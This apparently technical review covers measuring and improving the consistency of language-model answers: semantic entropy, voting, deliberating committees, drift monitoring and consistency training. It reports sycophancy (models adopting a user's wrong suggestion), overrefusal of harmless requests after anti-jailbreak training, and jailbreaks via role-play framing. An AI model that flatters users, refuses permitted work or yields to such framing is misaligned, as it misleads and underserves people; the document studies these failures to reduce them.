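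Ganesh and colleagues go further and conclude that detectors find consistency rather than correctness. They tested four simple detectors on three benchmarks, using 16 older models. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6. The detectors were clearly better at finding instability, but the six significant results for correctness suggest that their scores have some connection with it too.

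*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) saves computation by using a second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately. The second model therefore never checks unanimous answers, including errors the first model repeats in every sample. An operator should also send a random selection of unanimous answers to a second model or a person to estimate how many errors are getting through.

### Errors in grouping meanings

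The grouping step can also create false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in different groups and flagged the answer. An even split would score 0.69, even though the answers don't contradict each other.

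One remedy is to tell the LLM judge how precise the answer needs to be, for instance that answers with the same year count as equal. This works better than grouping all answers that do not contradict each other, because "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but those two dates contradict each other. Grouping conflicting answers is more dangerous than separating equivalent ones, because it makes an unstable answer look stable. For example, a judge that overlooks the difference between 6 mg and 8 mg will put conflicting doses in one group.

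Long answers are harder to compare because two texts may agree on some points and not others. Two biographies may cover different parts of a person's life without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, calculated the entropy over these and the original claim, and averaged the result across the claim's questions.

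In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model directly, but it requires many extra answers. A biography had about seven claims on average, so even two questions per claim, each answered three times, would require 42 extra answers per biography.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) instead samples 25 complete responses, checks whether each one supports, contradicts or does not address a claim, and calculates the entropy over these three outcomes. This avoids writing questions, but a true detail that only half the responses mention will look uncertain. A claim that all 25 responses contradict would have an entropy of 0, the same as one that all 25 support, so the software should also count contradictions.

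Several detectors can agree and still be wrong. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) looked at claims to which SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and a third detector had given similar scores. Human reviewers found many shared mistakes, both true claims that all three had flagged and false ones that all three had passed. One likely reason is that a model can make an early mistake and then confidently build on it.

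### Setting the threshold

The threshold should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of flagging a correct answer, and M the extra cost of letting a wrong answer through instead of catching it. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm costs £5 of an officer's time and a missed error costs £95, the operator should flag any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. An entropy score is not a probability, so the operator first needs people to check a sample of past answers. Suppose they find the following in 1,000 answers.

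| Entropy of ten samples | Answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Above 0, up to 0.6 | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Above 0.6, up to 1.0 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Above 1.0 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The best policy here is to flag every answer on which the samples disagree at all, which produces 225 false alarms and 21 misses and costs £3,120 in total. Flagging only scores above 0.6 would cost £3,870. If each false alarm cost £20, however, the limit would rise to about 17%, and flagging only scores above 0.6 would be cheaper, at £5,220 rather than £6,495. Flagging by disagreement cannot catch the 21 errors on which all the samples agree.

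Detection can also be treated as a statistical test with a limit on one kind of mistake, as Villani and colleagues do. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several detectors in this way. Such limits are useful but easy to misread. Suppose a test flags no more than 5% of correct answers and catches 80% of wrong ones. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it will catch 16 of them but may also flag as many as 49 correct answers, in which case about three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms.

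### What to do with a warning

The simplest response is to abstain. Farquhar and colleagues found that the remaining answers were more accurate when the system refused the questions with the highest entropy. Refusing has its own cost, though, since someone who asks about a benefit still needs to know whether they qualify. The software can often choose a better response by looking at how the answers differ:

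- If the groups reflect different readings of the question, the system should ask the user which one they mean.
- If the answers disagree about a fact, the system can search for a reliable source and try again.
- If several answers are defensible, it can show the alternatives.
- If a mistake could cause serious harm, it should send the case to a person, along with the conflicting answers.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a "safety gate in clinical workflows". This is a reasonable way to stop unstable answers, but it is dangerous to assume that the remaining answers are safe. In one of Ganesh and colleagues' examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct had to choose a treatment for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Whatever order the researchers put the options in, it chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A check that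 reordered the options and looked for a change in the answer would have let this one through.

An easily missed warning may not help much either. The International AI Safety Report found that people follow incorrect automated advice partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. That article covers research by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, which tested 11 models for accuracy and how often they declined to answer, and concluded that high variance undermines trust. The institute recommends telling people clearly about the risk of misinformation and whom they can contact for an answer.

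### Showing people the variation

Users may notice errors more easily if they can see how the answers differ. Chen and colleagues tested this with 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly used AI descriptions of images. Their software queried three models three times each about the same image. Participants received one description, a list of several, or a combined version. The combined version included a summary of where the descriptions matched and differed, and a single text that incorporated the differences, such as "the chair is red, pink, or magenta".

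With the combined version, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with one description. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing variations, and 11 liked the summary format best. Participants also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, which is an improvement only if they did not also doubt too many correct claims.

The study was small, and its participants could not check the images by sight, so the benefit may differ for other users. Still, a summary of disagreements seems better than a long list, especially for someone using a screen reader. The software can also show how many responses support each version, but it should not present this as the probability that the version is right, because 90% of responses could say a chair is red when it is pink.

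### Asking the same questions every day

Answers can also change over weeks as providers update their models and the facts change. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. It counts chatbots as consistent if they give "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is reworded.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results after ten weeks of daily questions. Staff annotated several chatbots' repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Answers to many of the questions were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions.

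Twenty-two questions a day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, so a handful of failures could be a very low rate, though each one still matters to the person who receives it. Full Fact also found faults that would not show up as inconsistency. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate every day is consistent, and its answer should change when it corrects the figure. A monitor therefore needs reference answers with dates.

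### Fixed test questions for silent updates

An operator can use the same idea to detect when a provider has changed a model without notice. Every day, the operator sends a fixed set of test questions with the same settings, stores the answers along with any version name the provider returns, and compares them with earlier results. The number of warnings in live use is a poor guide to model changes because it also changes when users start asking about different things.

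The set of test questions should include easy ones, to detect serious failures, and borderline ones, which are more likely to reveal a small change. It should also cover the task's usual output format and requests the system should refuse. Questions whose right answers change over time belong in a separate set. If the model runs on the operator's own deterministic server, any change in the text means that the model, the input or the setup has changed. With a sampled model, the operator has to compare how often each answer occurs.

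Suppose a model has long approved a borderline test case 60% of the time. With ten runs a day, the daily approval rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a day with 50% approvals is weak evidence of a change. Over a week of 70 runs, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and a drop to 40% would be strong evidence. Checking many questions also produces false alarms. With 50 questions and a 1% daily chance of a false alarm on each, the operator would see one about every two days, and should therefore repeat a suspicious test before acting on it.

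After a model update, the operator needs to check a new sample of answers and reset the threshold for warnings. A new model might trigger fewer warnings because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it repeats the same mistakes more consistently.

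## Stabilising answers without retraining the model

Most customers who use a model through an API cannot retrain it, but they can change the software around it to tidy the input, restrict the output, combine several answers or take the decision away from the model. All of these methods can make answers more consistent, including wrong answers.

| Method | Suits | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
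| Code decides after the model extracts the facts | Decisions with written rules | Writing and updating the rules | The rules ignore an unusual fact |
| Standard form for inputs | Messages that put the same few facts in many ways | Up to one extra model call | The form leaves out a relevant detail |
| Fixed answer format | Labels that other software reads | Very little | No option fits the case |
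| Stored, approved answers | Common questions with one right answer | Staff time for approval and updates | The answer is out of date, or belongs to a slightly different question |
| Average over several prompts | Judgements that shift with the form of the question | One call per prompt | All the prompts push the model the same way |
| Majority vote | Questions the model usually gets right | One call per vote | The vote settles on a common mistake |

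### Letting ordinary code decide

Take the shop that gives refunds within 30 days. If a model makes the decision, it has to find the purchase date in the customer's message, count the days and apply the limit, and its output can vary at each step. The shop could instead ask the model only for the date and leave the rest to a line of code that approves the refund if

request date − purchase date ≤ 30 days.

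The customer's tone or spelling can then affect the decision only by changing the extracted date. An error of one day changes the decision only if the date is close to the limit. An auditor can also check the extracted facts and the rule separately.

The rule usually fails when it doesn't account for a relevant fact. Suppose a customer bought a lamp on 3 March, received it on 20 April and asked for a refund the next day. Code that counts from the purchase date will refuse every time, although a sensible shop assistant would count from the delivery. The extraction step should therefore be able to return "not stated" and list other facts that may matter, and the software should send those cases to a person.

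Code cannot apply a standard such as "a reasonable excuse", but the operator can ask the model narrower questions, such as whether the customer was in hospital, and use code to combine the answers.

### Standard forms, fixed formats and stored answers

A standard form removes differences in wording before the model makes its decision. Write c(x) for the standard form of message x. If two messages have the same form,

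c(x) = c(x′),

then a model on a deterministic server must give both the same answer. The guarantee also covers messages that ought to get different answers. Suppose a tenant writes, "The boiler has been off since Friday and my baby has just come home from hospital." If the form records only "boiler, off since Friday", the repair will get the same priority as one in an empty flat.

Code can safely put dates into one format or list options in a fixed order. Summarising a message usually requires a model, and its summaries can vary too. A tester can check the summarising step separately by confirming that paraphrases of one message produce equivalent summaries and that messages differing in one important fact produce different ones. Giving the answering model the original text along with the summary protects against lost details, but it lets the wording influence the answer again.

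Restricting answers to fixed labels, such as "approve", "refuse" or "refer", stops harmless differences in phrasing from breaking software that reads the answers. It doesn't settle close decisions, because the model can still be split 52–48 between two labels. It can also lower accuracy if the model has to give a label immediately, as in the one-token tests with stray words. The model should be able to write out its working first, and the labels should include one for cases that fit none of the others.

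For common questions, staff can approve an answer once and have the software return it word for word. Requiring an exact match is safe but misses most rewordings. Matching by similarity catches more of them, but "Can I claim if I work 15 hours a week?" and "Can I claim if I work 25 hours a week?" are worded almost identically and may need opposite answers. Each stored answer also needs an expiry date and a note of where it applies.

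### Averaging over several prompts

Rerunning one prompt cannot remove an effect of its wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated this effect from rerun noise for questions asked in several forms. In the median test setup, the form of the question accounted for about 90% of the variance across forms and rerun noise for about 10%. For a task like this, an operator who can make five calls would do better to ask the question in five forms than to run one prompt five times.

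The prompts should be worded so that the same view requires a "yes" to one and a "no" to another. Suppose a model would favour approval 55% of the time but has a 10-point tendency to answer "no". It will answer "yes" to "Would it be right to approve this?" 45% of the time, and "no" to "Would it be wrong to approve this?" 65% of the time. Both answers favour approval, so averaging the two rates cancels the tendency and gives 55%. Averaging over five paraphrases of the first question would not remove it.

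Some errors persist however the question is presented. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, gave models two different sets of documents for each question. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to make an error on one version if it had made an error on the other, compared with 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 times for Mistral. This must be partly because some questions are harder than others, but the result suggests that averaging over presentations would correct few of Gemini's errors.

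### The arithmetic of voting

In a majority vote, the software samples several answers to the same prompt and keeps the most common one. Wang and colleagues popularised the method in 2023 as "self-consistency". According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the method raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

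P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²,

and two such panels agree with probability P² + (1 − P)².

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a majority of five is right | Two single answers agree | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 58% | 73% |
| 52% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% | 57% |

In the last row, voting makes the answers more consistent but less accurate. An operator who tracked only agreement would count this as an improvement. Voting also does little to stabilise close decisions. If a model picks one of two answers 52% of the time, two panels of 101 votes each would still disagree about 45% of the time.

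If there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, provided the wrong votes are spread out. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this as a margin:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here κ is the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer. If p is 40% and κ is 0.5, the margin is +0.10, and adding votes makes the right answer more likely to win. If κ is 0.9 with the same p, the margin is −0.14, and adding votes makes the right answer less likely to win.

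### Why answers from one model are not independent

Each sample is a separate random draw, but all of them come from the same model given the same text, so they tend to share the model's mistakes. The chance of a right answer therefore differs from question to question, which an average across questions does not show.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 40% of the time on another 40, for an average of 70%. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises accuracy only to 72%, whereas it would reach 84% if the model were right 70% of the time on every question. Consistency improves more. Two single attempts agree 70% of the time, while two five-attempt votes agree 82% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from the model repeating its mistakes on the hard questions more often.

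Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this pattern with two small models on 198 very hard science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Voting only when the first few samples disagreed did not help, because agreement was a poor sign of correctness. Among the questions with the most agreement, Llama's most common answer was right only 29% of the time.

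Stronger models do better on such questions, but they can have the same problem on others. In *LEAD* (2026), o4-mini's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was at most 8% at any step, and voting on each step works well there. In a checker-jumping puzzle, most steps had almost no errors. But on larger versions, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time, so no number of votes would correct those steps.

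Reasoning before answering does not make the samples independent. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. On a set of narrative puzzles, 62% of the initially wrong answers stayed the same after reasoning, compared with 26% on a broad knowledge test. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched in two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on and off. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model.

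This did not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions the model mostly got wrong. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote count, so an operator has little reason to use anything more complicated.

### Voting with different models

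Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models made more similar errors, even across companies.

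The formula for how much several wordings of one case are worth also applies to votes. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1 between votes, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. Votes beyond the first few mostly add computation.

To save computation, Shen and Yao consulted other models only when the main model's answer changed during its reasoning, which happened on about 17% of questions. Three different models then answered without seeing the earlier answers. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 for Qwen3-8B. At least one of the three, Llama-3.3-70B, was much larger than the main model, so some of the gain may come from using better models rather than from having them answer independently. The method also misses any wrong answer that stays the same throughout the reasoning.

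### Systematic error and variance

Statisticians divide error into a part that repeats and a part that varies:

mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance.

Suppose a claimant should receive £100 a week, and three runs of a model give £110, £120 and £130. The average is £120, so the systematic error is £20. Its square, 400, plus the variance of about 67 gives a mean squared error of about 467. Averaging many runs would remove the variance, and the claimant would get £120 every time.

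For answers that are simply right or wrong, with a probability p of being right, the same split is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

When a model answers correctly 40% of the time, its error is 0.600, of which 0.360 is systematic error and 0.240 is variance. Taking a majority vote over five answers raises the error to 0.683, of which 0.466 is systematic error and 0.217 is variance. Unlike averaging, voting can increase systematic error while reducing variance.

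Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how advanced AI will fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would make mostly systematic errors, while an erratic system's errors would come mostly from variance. They call variance's share of total error "error-incoherence".

The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on software repairs, and on safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They used at least 30 samples per question. Another experiment trained very small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a mathematical function.

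- **Longer reasoning:** variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was similar. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for most models.
- **Scale:** larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions. On the hardest ones the share tended to rise, but the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced systematic error faster than variance.
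- **Ensembling:** when the researchers averaged the probabilities from several o4-mini answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. Systematic error stayed the same, as the mathematics predicts.

The first result does not necessarily conflict with Althoubi's, because the two studies measured different things. Althoubi looked only at wrong answers and compared reasoning with no reasoning. Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning, and their measure of variance includes changes between right and wrong answers.

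### Criticism of the Hot Mess results

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent, and a broken one that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The arithmetic supports this objection. If a model passes a single pass-or-fail test with probability p, the variance's share of its error is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, and one that passes 10% of the time has 10%.

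RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers said that two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear increase in incoherence. One of those two is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence, which is weak evidence about language models. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent and describe the result for long tasks as the most robust.

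*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that result too, suggesting that a long argument can make more of the options seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it. This would explain the pattern without revealing anything about the models. The objection matters less to an operator, who only needs to know where answers vary. Repeated sampling seems to offer the most room for improvement on long tasks, but an agent often can't repeat them because it can't take back an email or a payment.

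### Committees that discuss before deciding

In a committee, several models or copies of one model exchange arguments before they decide. Discussion might correct individual mistakes, but it also makes the members' answers less independent.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (originally titled *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*), Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested five-agent committees on 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Each scenario had three options. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote an argument and gave numerical preferences.

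Qwen2.5-7B first ran on a deterministic setup, where exact reruns were identical. The committee of agents then received 20 versions of each scenario with the same meaning, some reworded and some only reformatted. The committees' preferences moved further apart over the rounds of discussion, and the final decision often changed. When the agents judged once, without discussion, the decision usually depended less on the wording, though not in every scenario. The discussion therefore seems to have amplified an existing sensitivity.

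Shimao and colleagues also reran identical committees through commercial APIs at temperature zero. On one health scenario, the growth rates they report imply that the distance between runs increased about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 for five copies of GPT-4.1-mini. Giving the copies roles, such as chair, raised this to 2.5-fold. For a committee of different models, the increase was 5-fold without roles and 2.4-fold with them. These figures do not measure how often the decision changed, and the researchers do not claim that the growth is mathematical chaos. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of 15 reduced the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

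In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, two of the researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), traced how such changes begin by slightly altering a model's internal numbers at selected tokens. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of trials where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, and in none where one token was far ahead. They continued 15 of the changed discussions to the end, and three reached a different decision. They did not run a matching test on a single model, so this experiment does not show that committees amplify changes more than one model would.

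In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), two copies of a small model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Allowing a one-sentence message before each move made play more stable in 20 of 24 combinations of model and setting, and the improvement was statistically significant in 17 of them. At temperature zero, messages improved stability in 11 combinations, reduced it in two and made no difference in the rest.

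But "stable" here means that average play changes smoothly from round to round. Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate over 100 games for each round and measured how closely the ten averages followed a smooth curve. If half the games were all cooperation and half all betrayal, the average would be 50% in every round and the score would be perfect, even though the two halves were opposites. Some of the worst scores at temperature zero came from models whose 100 games appear to have been identical but swung between cooperation and betrayal during each game. The study shows that short messages can make average play smoother, which does not contradict the finding that long discussions can make repeated runs diverge.

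Agreement within a committee is also weak evidence that its answer is right. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found that when a model debated itself, the discussion drifted towards an endpoint typical of that model, whatever the topic. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* warns that interaction can amplify the biases of individual models. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents that analysed the same data reached different results, and peer review by other agents did not remove the disagreement. Where results converged, the agents seemed to be imitating examples of good papers instead of evaluating the methods.

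Discussion may not improve quality enough to justify its cost either. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared three forms of discussion with selecting the best of several models' responses. Over 270 questions, the selected response had a win rate of 82.5%, against 13.8% for the best form of discussion, which also cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. Operators who want answers from several models should usually have them answer separately and count the votes, and use discussion only if tests on their own cases show that it helps.

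## Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes

A developer who can change a model's parameters can train it to respond to an altered input as it responds to the original. Researchers call this consistency training, and most have used it against sycophancy, because software can easily add a user's opinion to a question and check whether the answer follows it.

### One training pair from start to finish

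Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, match the model's outputs. "Bias" in their title means a misleading cue in the prompt, not unfair bias. Take the question "How many sides does a hexagon have? (A) five (B) six". The training has four steps:

1. The model answers the clean question, and the developer saves its response, including any reasoning. Suppose it answers B.
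2. Software adds a cue in front of the question: "I think the answer is A, but what do you think?"
3. The developer pairs the altered question with the saved response.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the saved response more likely after the altered question.

If x′ is the altered prompt and y the saved response, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

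where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. Suppose the response is the single token "B", which the model gives 90% of the time without the cue and 30% of the time with it. The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If training raises the 30% to 80%, the loss falls to about 0.22. Nobody has to tell the algorithm how many sides a hexagon has, because the target is whatever the model answered before.

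Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on 10,000 pairs mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model 23 percentage points more likely to give it. Training reduced the effect to 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers without any cues.

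The training also helped with eight kinds of cue that it had not included, such as irrelevant facts and wrongly labelled examples. Their average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with a fall to 38 for the control. The exception was the order of two options, which changed the model's choice 51% of the time before training and 49% after. The method needs a clean prompt to copy from, but options always have to come in some order, so no prompt is free of this cue.

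### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches the model's activations instead. In the hexagon pair, the text from "How many" onwards is the same in both prompts. The developer records the original model's activations for that text in the clean prompt, and then trains the model to produce similar ones when the cue comes first:

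L = average over t and l of ‖h(x′, t, l) − h₀(x, t, l)‖²

Here h(x′, t, l) is the list of activations at token t and layer l for the altered prompt, and h₀(x, t, l) is the original model's fixed list for the clean prompt. If each list had only two numbers, such as (5, −3) and (2, 1), the squared distance between them would be 3² + (−4)² = 25. The loss uses only the prompt's activations, so the developer does not need to save any responses.

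Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training. When they copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the altered prompt, the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they trained the model to produce such activations itself, the rate was only 64%.

### Results for Gemini and Gemma

The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models on the question sets that Chua and colleagues used. They also tried preference training, which rewards the answer the model gave without the cue and penalises the one it gave with the cue, and ordinary fine-tuning on saved answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

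The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the model did not follow a wrong suggestion. The second is its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when given no suggestions.

| Model | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching | Preference training | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
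| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that output and activation matching reduce sycophancy equally well. That conclusion is fair for the Gemma models but not for Gemini, where activation matching gained only 0.7 points, within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini had less room to improve because it already resisted most suggestions. The researchers had also turned its reasoning off, so the results may not apply to how people usually run such models.

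The last column shows the risk of reusing old training data. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's answers cut its accuracy by 24 points, while training it on Gemini's own answers cut it by about one point.

The researchers also trained the models to resist misleading framing, so that they would refuse a harmful request inside a role-play just as they would if asked directly. On one test, output matching reduced the share of such requests that Gemini answered from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation matching reduced it only to 52.2%. But output matching also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On a set of 105 of these, Gemini answered 98.1% before the training, 73.1% after output matching and 95.2% after activation matching. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this, but they did not test it.

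### Training on the model's current answers

Saved answers come from the model as it was before training, so the training never corrects the answers it gives as it changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by having the model answer the altered prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to give the same answer. For each token, the training uses the difference

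δₜ = ln p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability. In the hexagon example, the model answers A 70% of the time with the cue, and the frozen copy answers A 10% of the time without it. When the model answers A, δ is ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95, and training makes A less likely. When it answers B, δ is ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.10, and training makes B more likely. The average of δ, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is about 1.03. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

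Across three open models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. Training on saved answers reduced it to 11.2%. Some of the remaining 8.1% are mistakes the models would have made anyway, and the suggestion accounted for only 1 to 3 points.

The new method also did less damage to the models' abilities. Training gpt-oss-20b on saved answers against sycophancy lowered its scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy version lowered them by at most about 7. Models trained on-policy resisted misleading framing better when the testers adapted the framing to the trained model. The sycophancy test used new questions in the same format as the training questions, so it does not show how well the method handles other kinds of pressure. On-policy training also needs more computation, because the model has to generate new answers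 throughout training.

Han and colleagues used the same method to train models to mention a relevant fact rather than ignore an irrelevant one. The frozen copy received a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training received only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. On-policy training worked better than training on saved answers for two of the three models and equally well for the third.

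### Training for agreement between paraphrases

Learning to ignore a user's opinion does not make a model less sensitive to rewording. Chua and colleagues gave their trained model ten paraphrases of each of several hundred questions and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if all the answers agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after, and the control model also scored 1.10. A developer who wants answers to agree across paraphrases should therefore train on paraphrases.

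Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability p under each of two wordings. On the consistency score of Pres and colleagues, where each disagreement counts as −1, its average is

−2p(1 − p).

The score is highest when p is either 1 or 0. A model that is right 40% of the time scores −0.48. Dropping to 30% raises its score to −0.42, while improving to 50% lowers it to −0.50. Training on agreement alone would therefore push this model towards giving the wrong answer every time.

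For this reason, Pres and colleagues combine consistency with an ordinary training goal, such as giving correct answers:

total loss = correctness loss + λ × consistency loss

The number λ sets the weight on consistency. Suppose the correctness loss is −ln p and the consistency loss is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. With λ = 1, training raises p from 40% towards 100%. With λ = 10, training lowers p from 40% to about 6%, where the model's answers agree more often but are usually wrong. The developer therefore has to check accuracy as well as agreement when choosing λ.

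A correctness loss also guards against answers so cautious that they never conflict, such as "It depends". Pres and colleagues also suggest limiting how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Saved answers offer some protection too, because "It depends" would score badly against a saved "B".

Rate matching rewards a model for giving the suggested option about as often with the cue as without it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared it with output matching and two methods that match internal computations, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Rate matching needed 256 samples per question. It removed nearly all of the effect of the cue used in training on Llama, but after training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions even without a cue. A model that favours D appears to resist suggestions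 of A, B or C, so some of Gemma's apparent improvement came from being less responsive to the question.

### Which models are less sensitive to wording?

Comparisons of existing models give some clues about what else reduces sensitivity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models with five prompt templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. Instead of counting flips, they measured changes in the effects that words have only in combination. "Green hand", for example, can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. If v is the model's score for the correct answer with only certain words visible, the combined effect is

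I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither).

If this effect is a under one template and b under another, its instability is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

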